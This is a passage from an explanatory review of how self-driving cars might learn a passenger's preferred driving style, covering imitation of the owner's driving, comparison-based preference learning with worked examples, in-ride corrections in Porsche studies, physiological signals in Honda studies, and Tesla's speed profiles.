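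Schrum and colleagues looked for characteristics that might predict whether people would prefer a more cautious or more aggressive version of their own driving to an exact copy. People who scored high on conscientiousness tended to rate the cautious version above the copy, and the correlation was .71 for how competent the car seemed. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version above the copy for trust, competence and intelligence. This differs from the German Aerospace Center's results, in which drivers with small margins wanted larger ones. Schrum's team calls the analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and many possible correlations, some of these links may be due to chance.

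People also gave somewhat higher ratings to cars that seemed to drive like them, but the correlations were only .16 for trust, .27 for competence and .34 for intelligence. So perceived similarity seems to matter less here than in the 2017 experiment. The paper gives a p value of .001 for the trust correlation, but a correlation of .16 with 96 ratings should have a p value of about .12.

A single control for aggressiveness doesn't cover everything an owner might want to change, such as the gap to the car ahead. Moving along the aggressiveness direction had no significant effect on the shortest gap people kept. The team suggests that this is because drivers could overtake instead of following closely.

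MAVERIC can keep much of a person's driving style while changing how aggressive it is, but it doesn't determine how much to change the aggressiveness for each person. Schrum and colleagues leave that to future work. A personality questionnaire might help with a first guess, but the car would still need some evidence from the owner as a passenger.

### Does driving reveal what people want?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. A supporter of imitation could use this idea to dismiss some of the evidence that passengers prefer cautious driving. People may tell researchers that they like gentle rides, but when they drive, they face real delays and danger, and they choose a headway of 1.5 seconds. Their driving would then be better evidence of their preferences than their ratings, which they may give partly to sound responsible.

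This is a reasonable objection to surveys in which people only imagine a ride. It is weaker against experiments like Shah and colleagues', in which people set the car's driving style themselves and then experienced the result, because those settings are choices too.

A more basic problem is that driving with a 1.5-second gap to the car ahead and being driven with the same gap are different experiences. Given a choice between 1.5 and 2 seconds, Ines prefers 1.5 when she drives and 2 when she rides. These preferences would be inconsistent only if they applied to the same situation. Likewise, someone who walks briskly along a cliff path may still want a friend pushing them along it in a wheelchair to go slowly.

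This reply can be taken too far. If every change of circumstances made a new situation, no two choices could ever conflict, and we could learn nothing from past behaviour about what people want next. The change has to matter for a reason that researchers can test, such as having no pedals or being unable to anticipate the next turn. Without such a reason, we can sensibly assume that a preference carries over. Someone who always takes the coast road for the view will probably want the car to take it too.

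How people drive can also be a poor guide to how they want to drive. The formula from Ziebart and colleagues treats lapses as random departures from good driving, so if a driver regularly brakes hard only because they notice red lights late, the algorithm will infer that they don't mind hard braking much.

If choices are the best evidence, a designer should look at the choices people make while the car is driving. Schwager and colleagues recommend collecting data while the driver is using the assistance system, because the driver's interventions show what they want from it. But drivers who don't intervene aren't always satisfied, since they may put up with a poor setting because changing it is a nuisance.

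## Can a car learn the preferred style by asking for comparisons?

A car could ask passengers what they prefer instead of waiting for them to intervene. It shows or drives two versions of a manoeuvre, the passenger says which is better, and an algorithm updates its estimate of what the passenger wants. In small studies, people have liked the resulting driving style when they watched it on a screen. Much less evidence comes from people who were being driven, and some recent models described as learning preferences in fact learned from people's driving.

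### What one answer reveals

The method uses much the same choice formula as Ziebart and colleagues' version of inverse reinforcement learning, but for only two rides, A and B. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

where R is the reward and β is the sharpness of the person's choices. If β is 0, the person might as well toss a coin. If β is very large, they almost always pick the better ride. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve as that difference grows.

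After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability it assigns to each candidate set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ines keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds when she drives but wants 2 seconds as a passenger. Her reward for a headway h is −h − b/h. Suppose the designer thinks b is either 2.25 or 4, with equal probability. Ines tries rides at 1.5 and 2.5 seconds and chooses 2.5.

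| | If b = 2.25 | If b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at 1.5 s | −3.00 | −4.17 |
| Reward at 2.5 s | −3.40 | −4.10 |
| Probability of choosing 2.5 s, with β = 5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The belief in b = 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.12), or about 0.83. Someone with b = 4 would find the two rides almost equally good, so the answer is informative mainly because someone with b = 2.25 would rarely give it. If Ines had chosen 1.5 seconds, the belief in b = 4 would have fallen to 0.32.

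The result depends heavily on the sharpness β. With β = 1 instead of 5, the same answer would raise the belief only to 0.56. A designer who assumes people choose more consistently than they do will become too confident after a few answers.

### Which two rides should the car compare?

Random pairs can waste a passenger's time, because many reveal little. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had an algorithm design each pair to narrow down the possible weights as much as it could. In driving simulations, the algorithm found the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions this way.

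The algorithm rates a question by the "volume" its answer removes. An answer removes a lot of belief from weights that made it unlikely and little from weights that made it likely. Because the answer can't be known in advance, the algorithm looks for the pair whose less useful answer removes the most. For Ines, with β = 5 and equal starting beliefs, the rule gives these scores.

| Headways compared (s) | Belief in b = 4 if she picks the longer | Belief in b = 4 if she picks the shorter | Volume score |
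|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 and 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The comparison between 1.0 and 3.0 seconds is by far the best, because either answer nearly settles the question. But its volume score is no higher than that of the comparison between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and the highest score goes to a pair of identical rides, which reveals nothing. The rule favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, and an answer can be hard to predict because the passenger is guessing. The rule therefore works only if the two rides in every available pair are clearly different. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* still used it in 2026.

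The method in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses questions by balancing how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently the person could give it. This reduces guessing but not discomfort. To answer the best question in the table, Ines has to sit through one gap 50% shorter than she wants and another 50% longer. On a screen this causes her no discomfort, but in a real car a designer might ask a few more questions to make each one more comfortable.

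### Asking why as well as which

A choice between two rides gives little information, at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, still preferred comparisons to demonstrations, partly because people may not know what they want until they see it. To learn more from each comparison, they also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice. The possible answers included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

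Suppose Ines compares two rides and prefers the one that is slower and stays further from the car ahead. Her choice alone doesn't show which of the two differences she cares about. If she names distance as the reason, the algorithm raises the weight on distance more than the weight on speed. It assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest product of how much they care about it and how much the rides differ in it.

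In the user study in Basu's 2019 thesis, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with follow-up questions, and the algorithm learned one driving style from each set. The students then saw both styles in ten test situations and chose the one learned with follow-up questions 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether they would like to ride in the car.

This is good evidence that the follow-up question helps, but not that it is worth the effort. Twenty questions with follow-ups can produce forty answers, so a fairer test would have given the method without follow-ups more than 20 comparisons. The study also didn't test a style copied from each student's own driving, so it can't show whether asking people works better than copying them. And the students watched short overhead clips from a simple simulator, which is very different from riding in a car.

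The follow-up questions may have made the comparisons themselves easier. In a pilot study, Basu estimated a choice sharpness of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those with follow-ups. This means that people would choose a ride that was one point of reward better 83% of the time without follow-ups and over 99% of the time with them. Basu suggests this is because the algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features, so that the follow-up would have a clear answer. A designer could get some of the same benefit without follow-ups by comparing rides that differ in only one or two features.

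### Starting from the owner's driving

Learning from comparisons is slow at first, because the algorithm has to rule out many styles that hardly anyone would want. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) therefore start with a demonstration, use it to make a rough estimate of the person's weights, and then refine the estimate with comparisons. In a driving simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone.

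However, a computer produced those demonstrations by driving as well as possible according to the weights that the algorithm was trying to learn. The reduction from 30 questions to 10 therefore applies to people who drive exactly as they want to be driven. Palan and colleagues note that people may not, and cite the 2017 driving experiment as an example. They also tested the method with 15 people and a robot arm, and it did better than learning from demonstrations alone. But those demonstrations were poor because the arm was hard to control. Ines has no trouble controlling a car, but her demonstrations would still mislead it about the gap she wants as a passenger.

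Suppose the car records her driving on ten occasions, and each time she keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds, one of the four options in the earlier example (1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0). With a sharpness of 5, a person with b = 2.25 would choose 1.5 seconds 54% of the time, and a person with b = 4 would do so 27% of the time. If the algorithm treats her recordings as samples of what she wants as a passenger, each one roughly doubles the odds in favour of b = 2.25. After ten recordings, the odds against the correct value, b = 4, are about 1,200 to 1.

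Comparisons can undo this, but slowly. If the car keeps asking her to choose between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, it will need about 12 questions on average to get back to even odds. More driving data would make this car worse at learning what she wants. After 100 recordings, it would need well over 100 questions.

The simplest remedy is to give the recordings less weight. If all ten together count as one recording, the odds against b = 4 start at only 2 to 1, and a single choice of 2.5 seconds over 1.5 raises the probability of b = 4 to 0.71. Theiner and colleagues similarly treat artificial answers based on human driving as noisier than the passenger's own answers.

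Their test used recordings of 22 laps round a 2.4-kilometre track, in five driving styles. Four styles supplied the artificial answers, and the fifth simulated the passenger. With the artificial answers, the algorithm found a style in its first comparison that took about 60 comparisons to match without them. At two laps per comparison, 60 comparisons would require nearly 290 kilometres of driving, so some kind of head start seems essential. But the simulated passenger always preferred the ride most like a recorded human driver's, so the test can't show how well the method would work for someone like Ines.

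Before asking for comparisons, a car can get a starting style from sources other than its owner. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) first tunes a car's planner on a numerical measure and then uses comparisons. This worked clearly better than using comparisons alone. A designer could also start with the style that earlier passengers liked best.

Palan and colleagues also keep the demonstration as an option in the comparisons, which would suit cars well. The person ranks it against two new alternatives, and the winner goes into the next round. An owner's usual style would then remain an option until they preferred another. If they never did, the car would have good evidence that this owner wants it to drive the way they do.

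### What recent models count as a preference

In research on driving models, "preference" often means something other than a passenger's choice between rides. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) both describe their models as aligned with human preferences. The table compares their data with those of two other recent projects.

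| Project | What it uses as preference data | Was anyone driven by the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 people's own driving in a simulator, and questionnaires about them | No |
| Li and colleagues | Recorded clips of aggressive human driving | No |
| Theiner and colleagues | Choices by a simulated passenger | No |
| *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* | Emotion scores of simulated passengers | No |

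*Drive My Way* essentially trains a driving model to imitate individual people. Thirty people drove through 20 situations, such as merging and overtaking, with a gaming wheel and pedals, and answered questions about their background and driving history. A neural network learned to match each person's profile to their driving, and training then rewarded the driving model for acting as that person had. The model could also imitate people whose driving it had not trained on, using only their profiles.

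Ten evaluators compared the results with the drivers' own recordings and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers in the training data, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two who were not. This is decent evidence that the model can reproduce a recognisable style, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask whether the drivers would like to be driven that way.

The model also accepts instructions such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work", so a passenger can ask for something other than their usual style. It averaged 28 km/h on the test routes with aggressive instructions and 22 km/h with conservative ones. A language model, with experts checking its work, decided how much weight such instructions should give to safety, speed and comfort, but a passenger who says "I'm tired" may want either a gentler ride or to get home sooner.

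Wang and colleagues also compared their model with the one in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), which takes the relative importance of speed and comfort as an input. A passenger could in principle supply these weights, but for the comparison they calculated them from each test driver's driving, so "preference" again meant recorded driving style.

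Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, began with moments when drivers had taken over from an automated system. They sorted these takeovers into categories such as "too conservative" and used them to find situations in which driving style matters. A takeover is evidence of what someone wants while being driven. However, the team then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive driving and rewarded the model for planning paths close to those in the clips. The model therefore learned how assertive drivers drive, but the clips are not evidence that those drivers, or anyone else, would want to be driven that way.

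Five professional annotators compared pairs of planned paths and judged which better matched the required style. They rated the new model as better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases. That figure includes ties, so they preferred the original in the other 25%. The team had also picked 199 clips in which the original model's style was clearly wrong, which made it easier to beat. The annotators were judging whether a path was aggressive enough, which doesn't show whether they would want to ride in the car.

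*Preference-Adaptive Control* is closer to what a passenger would want from such a system. It compares whole trips by the passenger's average emotion score, assuming that people prefer the trip on which they felt better. Passengers then wouldn't have to remember and compare two long journeys. So far the emotions come from simulated passengers. With real people, the designers would have to check the assumption, because someone might feel calmer on a slow trip and still choose the fast one when they need to get to work.

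### What the answers leave out

A passenger can compare only the rides on offer. If Ines chooses 1.5 seconds over 1.0, the probability the car assigns to b = 4 rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, because almost anyone would make that choice. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2017 that what an algorithm learns depends strongly on the situations and rides that people see. As with best-worst scaling, the answers also don't show whether she likes any of the rides, so unless she can answer "neither", the car will record a preference even when she dislikes both.

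The algorithm also can't learn that a passenger cares about a feature missing from the reward, however many comparisons it asks for. If the reward includes headway in seconds but not distance in metres, and the passenger cares about metres, the algorithm will fit the answers as well as it can with the wrong feature, and may become very confident. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had a neural network learn additional features from people's answers. This predicted their choices better than the designer's features alone and gave each user a distinct result. However, people may not understand a learned feature well enough to answer a question about it.

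Short clips are a particularly doubtful guide to what passengers want. Like a simulator that doesn't move, they can make a harsh style seem better than it is. They also hide how much time slower driving adds to a trip. Driving at 110 km/h instead of 100 saves one second over a ten-second clip, which nobody would notice, but nearly three minutes over 50 kilometres, which a commuter might. The first error favours harsh styles and the second favours slow ones, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Starkey and Charlton's warning about relying on videos applies here too.

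Preferences can also change. The standard calculation assumes the weights are fixed, so an answer from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday. Suppose Ines is nervous in her first week and gives 20 answers in favour of long gaps. If she later relaxes, the car may need about as many new answers to learn her new preference. A designer could make older answers count less, or have the car occasionally ask about a style the passenger rejected months ago.

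A passenger's preferences can change within a single trip. Basu gives the example of a passenger who is happy to let another car merge, then gets annoyed when it dawdles and wants to overtake it. If the car asks about these moments separately, the two answers look inconsistent. Basu tried asking questions in sequence, with each new pair of clips continuing from the last, and had an algorithm learn two sets of weights and what made people switch between them. This was slow even in simulation, where the test runs used 600 questions. In a study with ten people, each person's two sets of weights were nearly the same, and Basu found no significant evidence that people switched. Basu attributes this partly to the difficulty of producing real annoyance with a simulation.

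### Other people on the road

The passenger's choice also affects people in other cars, whom the car doesn't ask. If a passenger barely minds being close to other cars, with b = 0.25, the best headway by the formula is √0.25, or half a second. The driver in front might find this frightening, and neither car would have much room for error. Very cautious choices affect others too, because a lane in which every car keeps a three-second gap carries only a little over half as many cars as one with 1.5-second gaps.

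Li and colleagues give examples of their model's improved style. Before the additional training, it planned to follow behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Afterwards, it planned to go round them in the oncoming lane, in one case with a vehicle approaching. In another example, it passed a vulnerable road user at a much higher speed. The team describe this as more efficient. A passenger comparing the two styles might well agree, but the person being overtaken probably wouldn't.

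Safety therefore has to be a fixed limit on what the car may do, such as a minimum headway, with the passenger choosing only among the styles that remain. If it were just another weight for the passenger to adjust, enough answers in favour of fast, close driving would eventually outweigh it. The limit must also apply to the rides the car asks the passenger to compare. Theiner and colleagues' planner works this way. Its limits on speed, grip and the edges of the road stay the same whatever the passenger says, and the comparisons affect only how it trades travel time against acceleration and jerk.

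In *RESPOND* (2025), the user looks at a proposed action, such as staying in lane, and can suggest another, such as accelerating. The system turns the suggestion into a rule for similar situations, but gives such rules priority only when its measure of risk is below a threshold. How well this protects other people depends on how good that measure is.

In *Drive My Way*, by contrast, the instruction changes the safety margin itself. The model gets a safety reward for keeping the time to a possible collision above a minimum, and that minimum is lower when the passenger asks for aggressive driving. The model completed 67% of its test routes successfully with aggressive instructions and 72% with conservative ones. Some of that difference may come from the greater weight on speed under aggressive instructions, but a passenger in a hurry shouldn't be able to lower the minimum.

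## Can settings and corrections during the ride do better?

A car can also learn from what people do while it is driving, such as pressing the accelerator because it is too slow. In a simulator study from Porsche, people were more satisfied with a car that remembered such corrections than with one that didn't. Corrections avoid the main weakness of recorded manual driving because people make them in response to how the car drives. But they show which way the car's driving should change better than they show how much, and people who put up with a ride they dislike don't make any.

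### What do commuters correct?

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsche employees a car for a week of commuting. It had the company's level 1 speed controller, which obeys the speed limit, slows for bends and follows other cars while the driver steers. Whenever participants overrode it or changed its set speed, they said aloud why. The 17 people with usable recordings made 3,335 corrections over 4,334 km, or one every 1.7 minutes.

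With each person weighted equally, 54% of the corrections reflected personal preference. Another 28% were for traffic situations that the system wasn't designed to handle, such as giving way or stopping at a red light, and 12% compensated for wrong map or sensor information. About 2% were accidental.

In most of their personal corrections, people asked for more speed. On straight roads, 85% of the corrections sped the car up, usually by setting a speed slightly above the legal limit. Fifteen of the 17 people did this at least once, and only three ever set a speed below the limit. People also mostly wanted to go faster at roundabouts, but in turns they asked to slow down about as often as to speed up. Hardly any corrections concerned the distance to the car ahead, although the team didn't count changes to the following-gap setting.

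This does not contradict the experiments in which people wanted a more cautious ride than their own, because a correction shows how the ride someone wants differs from the ride the car is giving them, not from their own driving. The Porsche system never exceeds the limit on its own and speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher one. Someone who drives at 108 km/h in a 100 zone and would like to be driven at 104 will correct this car upwards, even though they want it to drive more cautiously than they do.

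People who made more corrections per minute were less satisfied with the system (a correlation of −.60), and all 17 participants agreed that needing fewer would make them more satisfied. The correlation was −.53 for corrections the system could in principle have made unnecessary and −.32 for those in situations it wasn't designed to handle. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing at things it isn't meant to do, but with only 17 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

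### Turning a pedal press into a new speed

In their 2026 study, Schwager and colleagues had the controller learn from such corrections. They decided against copying manual driving because studies conflict on whether people want that, and against replaying the corrections exactly because people tend to react late and then overcorrect. One commuter pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two lower speed limits, and explained that the car should have slowed later and more smoothly. Replaying the four presses would make the car slow later, but not more smoothly.

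The system therefore builds a compromise between its own speed and the driver's. Suppose a driver, Jonas, is approaching a sign where the limit falls from 100 to 70 km/h. The car begins to slow 300 metres before the sign and loses 10 km/h every 100 metres. Jonas finds this too early, so after the first 100 metres he presses the accelerator for the next 100, which takes the car from 90 back up to 95 km/h. He then lets the system slow down for the sign.

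| Distance from where the car begins to slow (m) | System's own speed (km/h) | Speed with Jonas's correction | Correction after shifting | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 92.5 |
| 150 | 85 | 92.5 | 95 | 90 |
| 200 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 87.5 |
| 300 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first step allows for his reaction time. If he pressed the pedal at 100 metres, he was probably already unhappy before that. The system stretches the correction backwards by half its length, so that it still ends at 200 metres but starts at 50. For each point d of the correction, the formula is

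new position = d − 0.5 × (end − d)

The start can move back by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds (75 metres at 90 km/h), and it moves less near sharp bends.

Jonas was doing 90 km/h when he pressed the pedal, but the car was still doing 95 at the 50-metre mark. To avoid a sudden jump, the system adds the 5 km/h difference at the start of the stretched correction and gradually reduces this addition to zero by the end. The result is a steady 95 km/h from 50 to 200 metres. The system then averages this with its own speed, which gives the last column, and smooths the curve. On the next drive, the car follows the new speeds, and Jonas can correct them again.

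Changes to the set speed are simpler because the driver has chosen a number, which the system adopts without averaging. The system also stores every adjustment for the place on the route where it was made, because the team had found that drivers consistently correct the car in a few particular bends and leave it alone in similar ones. This makes the system precise on a commute, but it has no stored adjustments to use on a new road.

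Averaging protects against exaggerated corrections. If Jonas wanted about 88 km/h at the 200-metre mark and pressed too hard, the car gets it right after one drive. If he did want 95, he has to press again. Ignoring the shifting and smoothing, the car's speed there would go from 80 to 87.5 and then to 91.25 km/h, where it would stay if he doesn't correct differences under 5 km/h. A car that had started too fast, at 110 km/h, would come down to 102.5 and then to 98.75 before he stopped correcting it. His final speed would therefore depend on the car's starting speed, much as people in the earlier experiment settled on different following gaps depending on where the car started.

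### Were people more satisfied?

Schwager and colleagues tested the system with 43 internally recruited regular users of driver assistance. The participants drove a winding 4.5-kilometre country road in a moving simulator, and each drive took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, they did two drives with the ordinary system, correcting it as they liked, and a third without corrections. They then did the same with the learning system, which started from the corrections they had made on their second drive with the ordinary system.

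| | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any correction active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Forty of the 43 people rated the learning system's speeds higher. For general satisfaction, 34 rated the system higher and six rated it lower. The average gain in satisfaction was about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual differences in rating, which is large for a system that had only a few minutes of each person's corrections to learn from.

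Part of the drop from 39.8% to 12.4% comes from how the team counted interventions, though drivers did have less to do. With the ordinary system, a driver who set the car 5 km/h above the limit counted as intervening for as long as that setting lasted. The learning system stored the setting, and the team counted only new changes. The pedal figures are therefore the fairest measure of how much less people intervened.

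Everyone tried the ordinary system first, because the learning system needed their corrections to learn from. Practice probably doesn't explain why they made fewer corrections with the learning system. In tests before the commuter study, people used the system cautiously at first and began to correct it only once they were familiar with it, so practice might have led to more corrections. It is harder to rule out an effect on the ratings. The team had told participants that the systems would adjust to their preferences in some way, which was true of only one of them, and the ordinary system may have disappointed people by not adjusting.

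The study also can't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. If most participants wanted more speed than the ordinary system gave them, as the commuters did, a car that drove slightly faster for everyone might have done nearly as well. The team could test this by also having each person ride at the speeds the car had learned from someone else. If people preferred their own learned speeds, learning from each driver would be worthwhile.

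Some participants liked the new speeds but were less satisfied with the system overall, because the car drove faster or slower than the number on the display without explanation. The car also learned from accidental presses, and the people affected found it irritating to undo the changes. On real roads, it would also have to avoid learning from a driver's braking at a red light, or it would slow down at the same place when the light was green. Schwager and colleagues propose sorting the corrections automatically and learning only from those a driver makes repeatedly in the same place.

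### When people don't correct the car

The learning system treats a stretch of road without corrections as satisfactory. In the commuter study, 13 of the 17 people agreed that they were satisfied with the system in situations where they hadn't intervened. Three were neutral and one disagreed, so for about a quarter of them, making no correction didn't mean that the ride was good.

Some preferences also take more effort to express than others. In the Porsche system, pressing the accelerator overrides the car only until the driver lets go, but touching the brake switches the system off, and the driver has to turn it on again. A driver may therefore press the accelerator briefly when the car takes a bend slightly too slowly, but do nothing when it goes slightly too fast. If many drivers do this, a car that learns from pedal use will gradually become faster than they would like. Designers could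 reduce the problem by making it as easy to ask for less speed as for more.

These drivers were still steering and watching the road, so their corrections show what people want from a car that controls only its speed. This is closer to what passengers want than manual driving is, but it is not the same.

Passengers in a robotaxi can't reach the pedals, so they need another way to signal that something is wrong, such as a screen with sliders. In *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, 11 people rode in a simulated fully automated car and could change its speed, headway and other settings during the ride. Most found settings that suited them before the ride ended, and their average agreement that such controls would support them was 4.38 out of 5. As in the tuning study by Shah and colleagues, people could feel the result of each change, which a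 questionnaire can't offer. But people who come to a laboratory to try out a control will use it more readily than passengers on an ordinary trip.

Passengers could also tell the car what they want, which is the approach in *Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* (2025). A spoken request such as "slower, I feel sick" can include a reason, which a pedal press can't, but the car still has to work out how much to slow down.

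### Could the car tell without being asked?

Engineers at Honda have tried to detect dissatisfaction from people's bodies and behaviour. In *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) put 36 people, mostly of student age, in a simulated level 2 car that drove through a city. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, a glove with 65 pressure sensors and a device that measured heart rate and sweating. Other sensors measured how far their feet were from the pedals.

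The car had four driving styles. It drove at about 50 km/h and could brake at 6 metres per second squared in the most aggressive style, and drove at about 40 km/h and braked at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared in the most defensive. After events such as a pedestrian crossing, the simulator paused and asked whether people wanted the car to drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same. Technical problems reduced the data to 932 answers from 28 people. People wanted no change in 660 of these answers, a more defensive car in 202 and a more aggressive one in 70.

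When people wanted a more defensive car, they had looked more at the road and other vehicles, and had more of the sudden rises in sweating that go with stress. When they wanted a more aggressive car, they had looked more at the sky and gripped the wheel more steadily, and Zheng and colleagues suggest they may have been bored. The patterns are plausible, but the team tested them as if every answer came from a different person.

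They then trained a program to predict the answers from 89 measurements. To check that it would work for new drivers, they tested it on people whose data it had not seen. It was right 76% of the time, or 77% when it first estimated how much the person trusted the car. A program that always predicted "no change" would be right 71% of the time, since 660 of the 932 answers were the same. (The paper's conclusion gives the best accuracy as 79.86%, which doesn't match its results section.)

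Accuracy makes the program look weaker than it is, because one answer was so common. A better measure is how often it gives a higher score to a case where someone wanted a particular change than to a case where they didn't. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time, and the program got it right 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the answer. So the measurements contain information about what people want. The most useful measurements were the simplest ones: how aggressively the car was already driving and whether the person had just taken over. In a related study, *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues also found that trust, the situation, pressing the brake and the car's current aggressiveness were among the main things linked to people's preferences. An ordinary car could record most of these without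 a glove.

A body signal is also harder to interpret than a pedal press. A passenger may sweat because the car is too close to a lorry, because the lorry is driving badly or because they are late. A car could use such signals to decide when to show the passenger a question, since an unnecessary question would do little harm, and change its driving style only after the passenger answers.

About three quarters of the requests for change in Honda's simulator were for more caution, while Porsche's commuters mostly wanted more speed. The same people could make both kinds of request, because some of the Honda cars braked very hard and the Porsche system strictly obeyed the law. A manufacturer can use these counts to improve its own car, but they don't show whether people in general want to be driven cautiously.

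### What cars on the road offer and learn

The Hyundai and Kia cruise controls described earlier learn from manual driving, while Tesla relies mainly on settings. Besides "Sloth", "Standard" and "Mad Max", its menu includes "Chill", in which the car tends to use slower lanes and changes lane as little as possible, and "Hurry", in which it drives faster and changes lane more than in "Standard". According to the release notes quoted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025), more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. The car's speed also depends on speed limits, surrounding traffic and how other Teslas have driven on the same roads, according to Tesla's manual.

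In 2026 Tesla began moving towards learning from corrections. In June, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that cars would remember where their owners like to park. In July, after an owner complained that the car kept leaving the carpool lane, Musk said that cars would start to remember each person's interventions and adapt to their preferences, as 凤凰网 reported. Tesla had also added a menu that asks drivers why they took over. The answers could provide the reason for a correction, which a pedal press alone doesn't, provided that people answer carefully instead of choosing any option to dismiss the menu.

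Version 15 of the software, which reached early users in November 2026, has a first, narrow form of this. It can slow down for speed cameras, but if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, it remembers, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. It also uses the owner's parking history to help choose a space. Waiting for a second override is a sensible way to avoid learning from an accidental one. It doesn't help much when the driver is in a hurry, since two late mornings would be enough to teach the car not to slow down. Other road users also might not want the car to learn to pass speed cameras without slowing.

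Most of what Tesla can learn from interventions may be about parking. Musk has said that parking at the destination is "by far the biggest reason" people now intervene, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Those interventions show where someone wants the car to stop but reveal little about whether they like how it brakes.

### Why people choose a setting

The setting a passenger chooses is better evidence of what they want than their manual driving, because they choose it for a car that is driving them and can change it if they dislike the result. Their choice also doesn't depend on how well they can drive.

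But people also make choices for reasons other than enjoying the ride. An owner who is late may select "Hurry" and dislike every lane change. Tesla's cars keep the last profile selected for the next trip, so the owner may still be riding in "Hurry" at the weekend, when they have plenty of time. After a month, the car's records would seem to show a steady preference for a fast ride, though the owner had chosen it only once.

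The starting setting matters too. Tesla's default is "Sloth", the slowest profile. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) argues that this helps beginners, who may be alarmed when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they switch it on. The default also makes the popularity of "Sloth" hard to interpret. Suppose that 60 of 100 new owners never open the menu, and that of the 40 who try other profiles, 8 go back to "Sloth" and 32 settle on something faster. Then 68% of owners would be using the slowest profile, although only 20% of those who had compared it with others preferred it. Some of the 60 may be happy with it, but the count can't show how many.

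Tesla could estimate how strongly the default affects people by comparing owners who started just before the default became "Sloth" with those who started just after. If the two groups were using different profiles six months later, at least some of them would be riding in a style they hadn't really chosen. To separate comfort from hurry, the company could compare the profiles each person uses on the same road on workday mornings and at weekends. If someone chooses "Hurry" only on the way to work, the car should offer it then and drive more gently the rest of the time.
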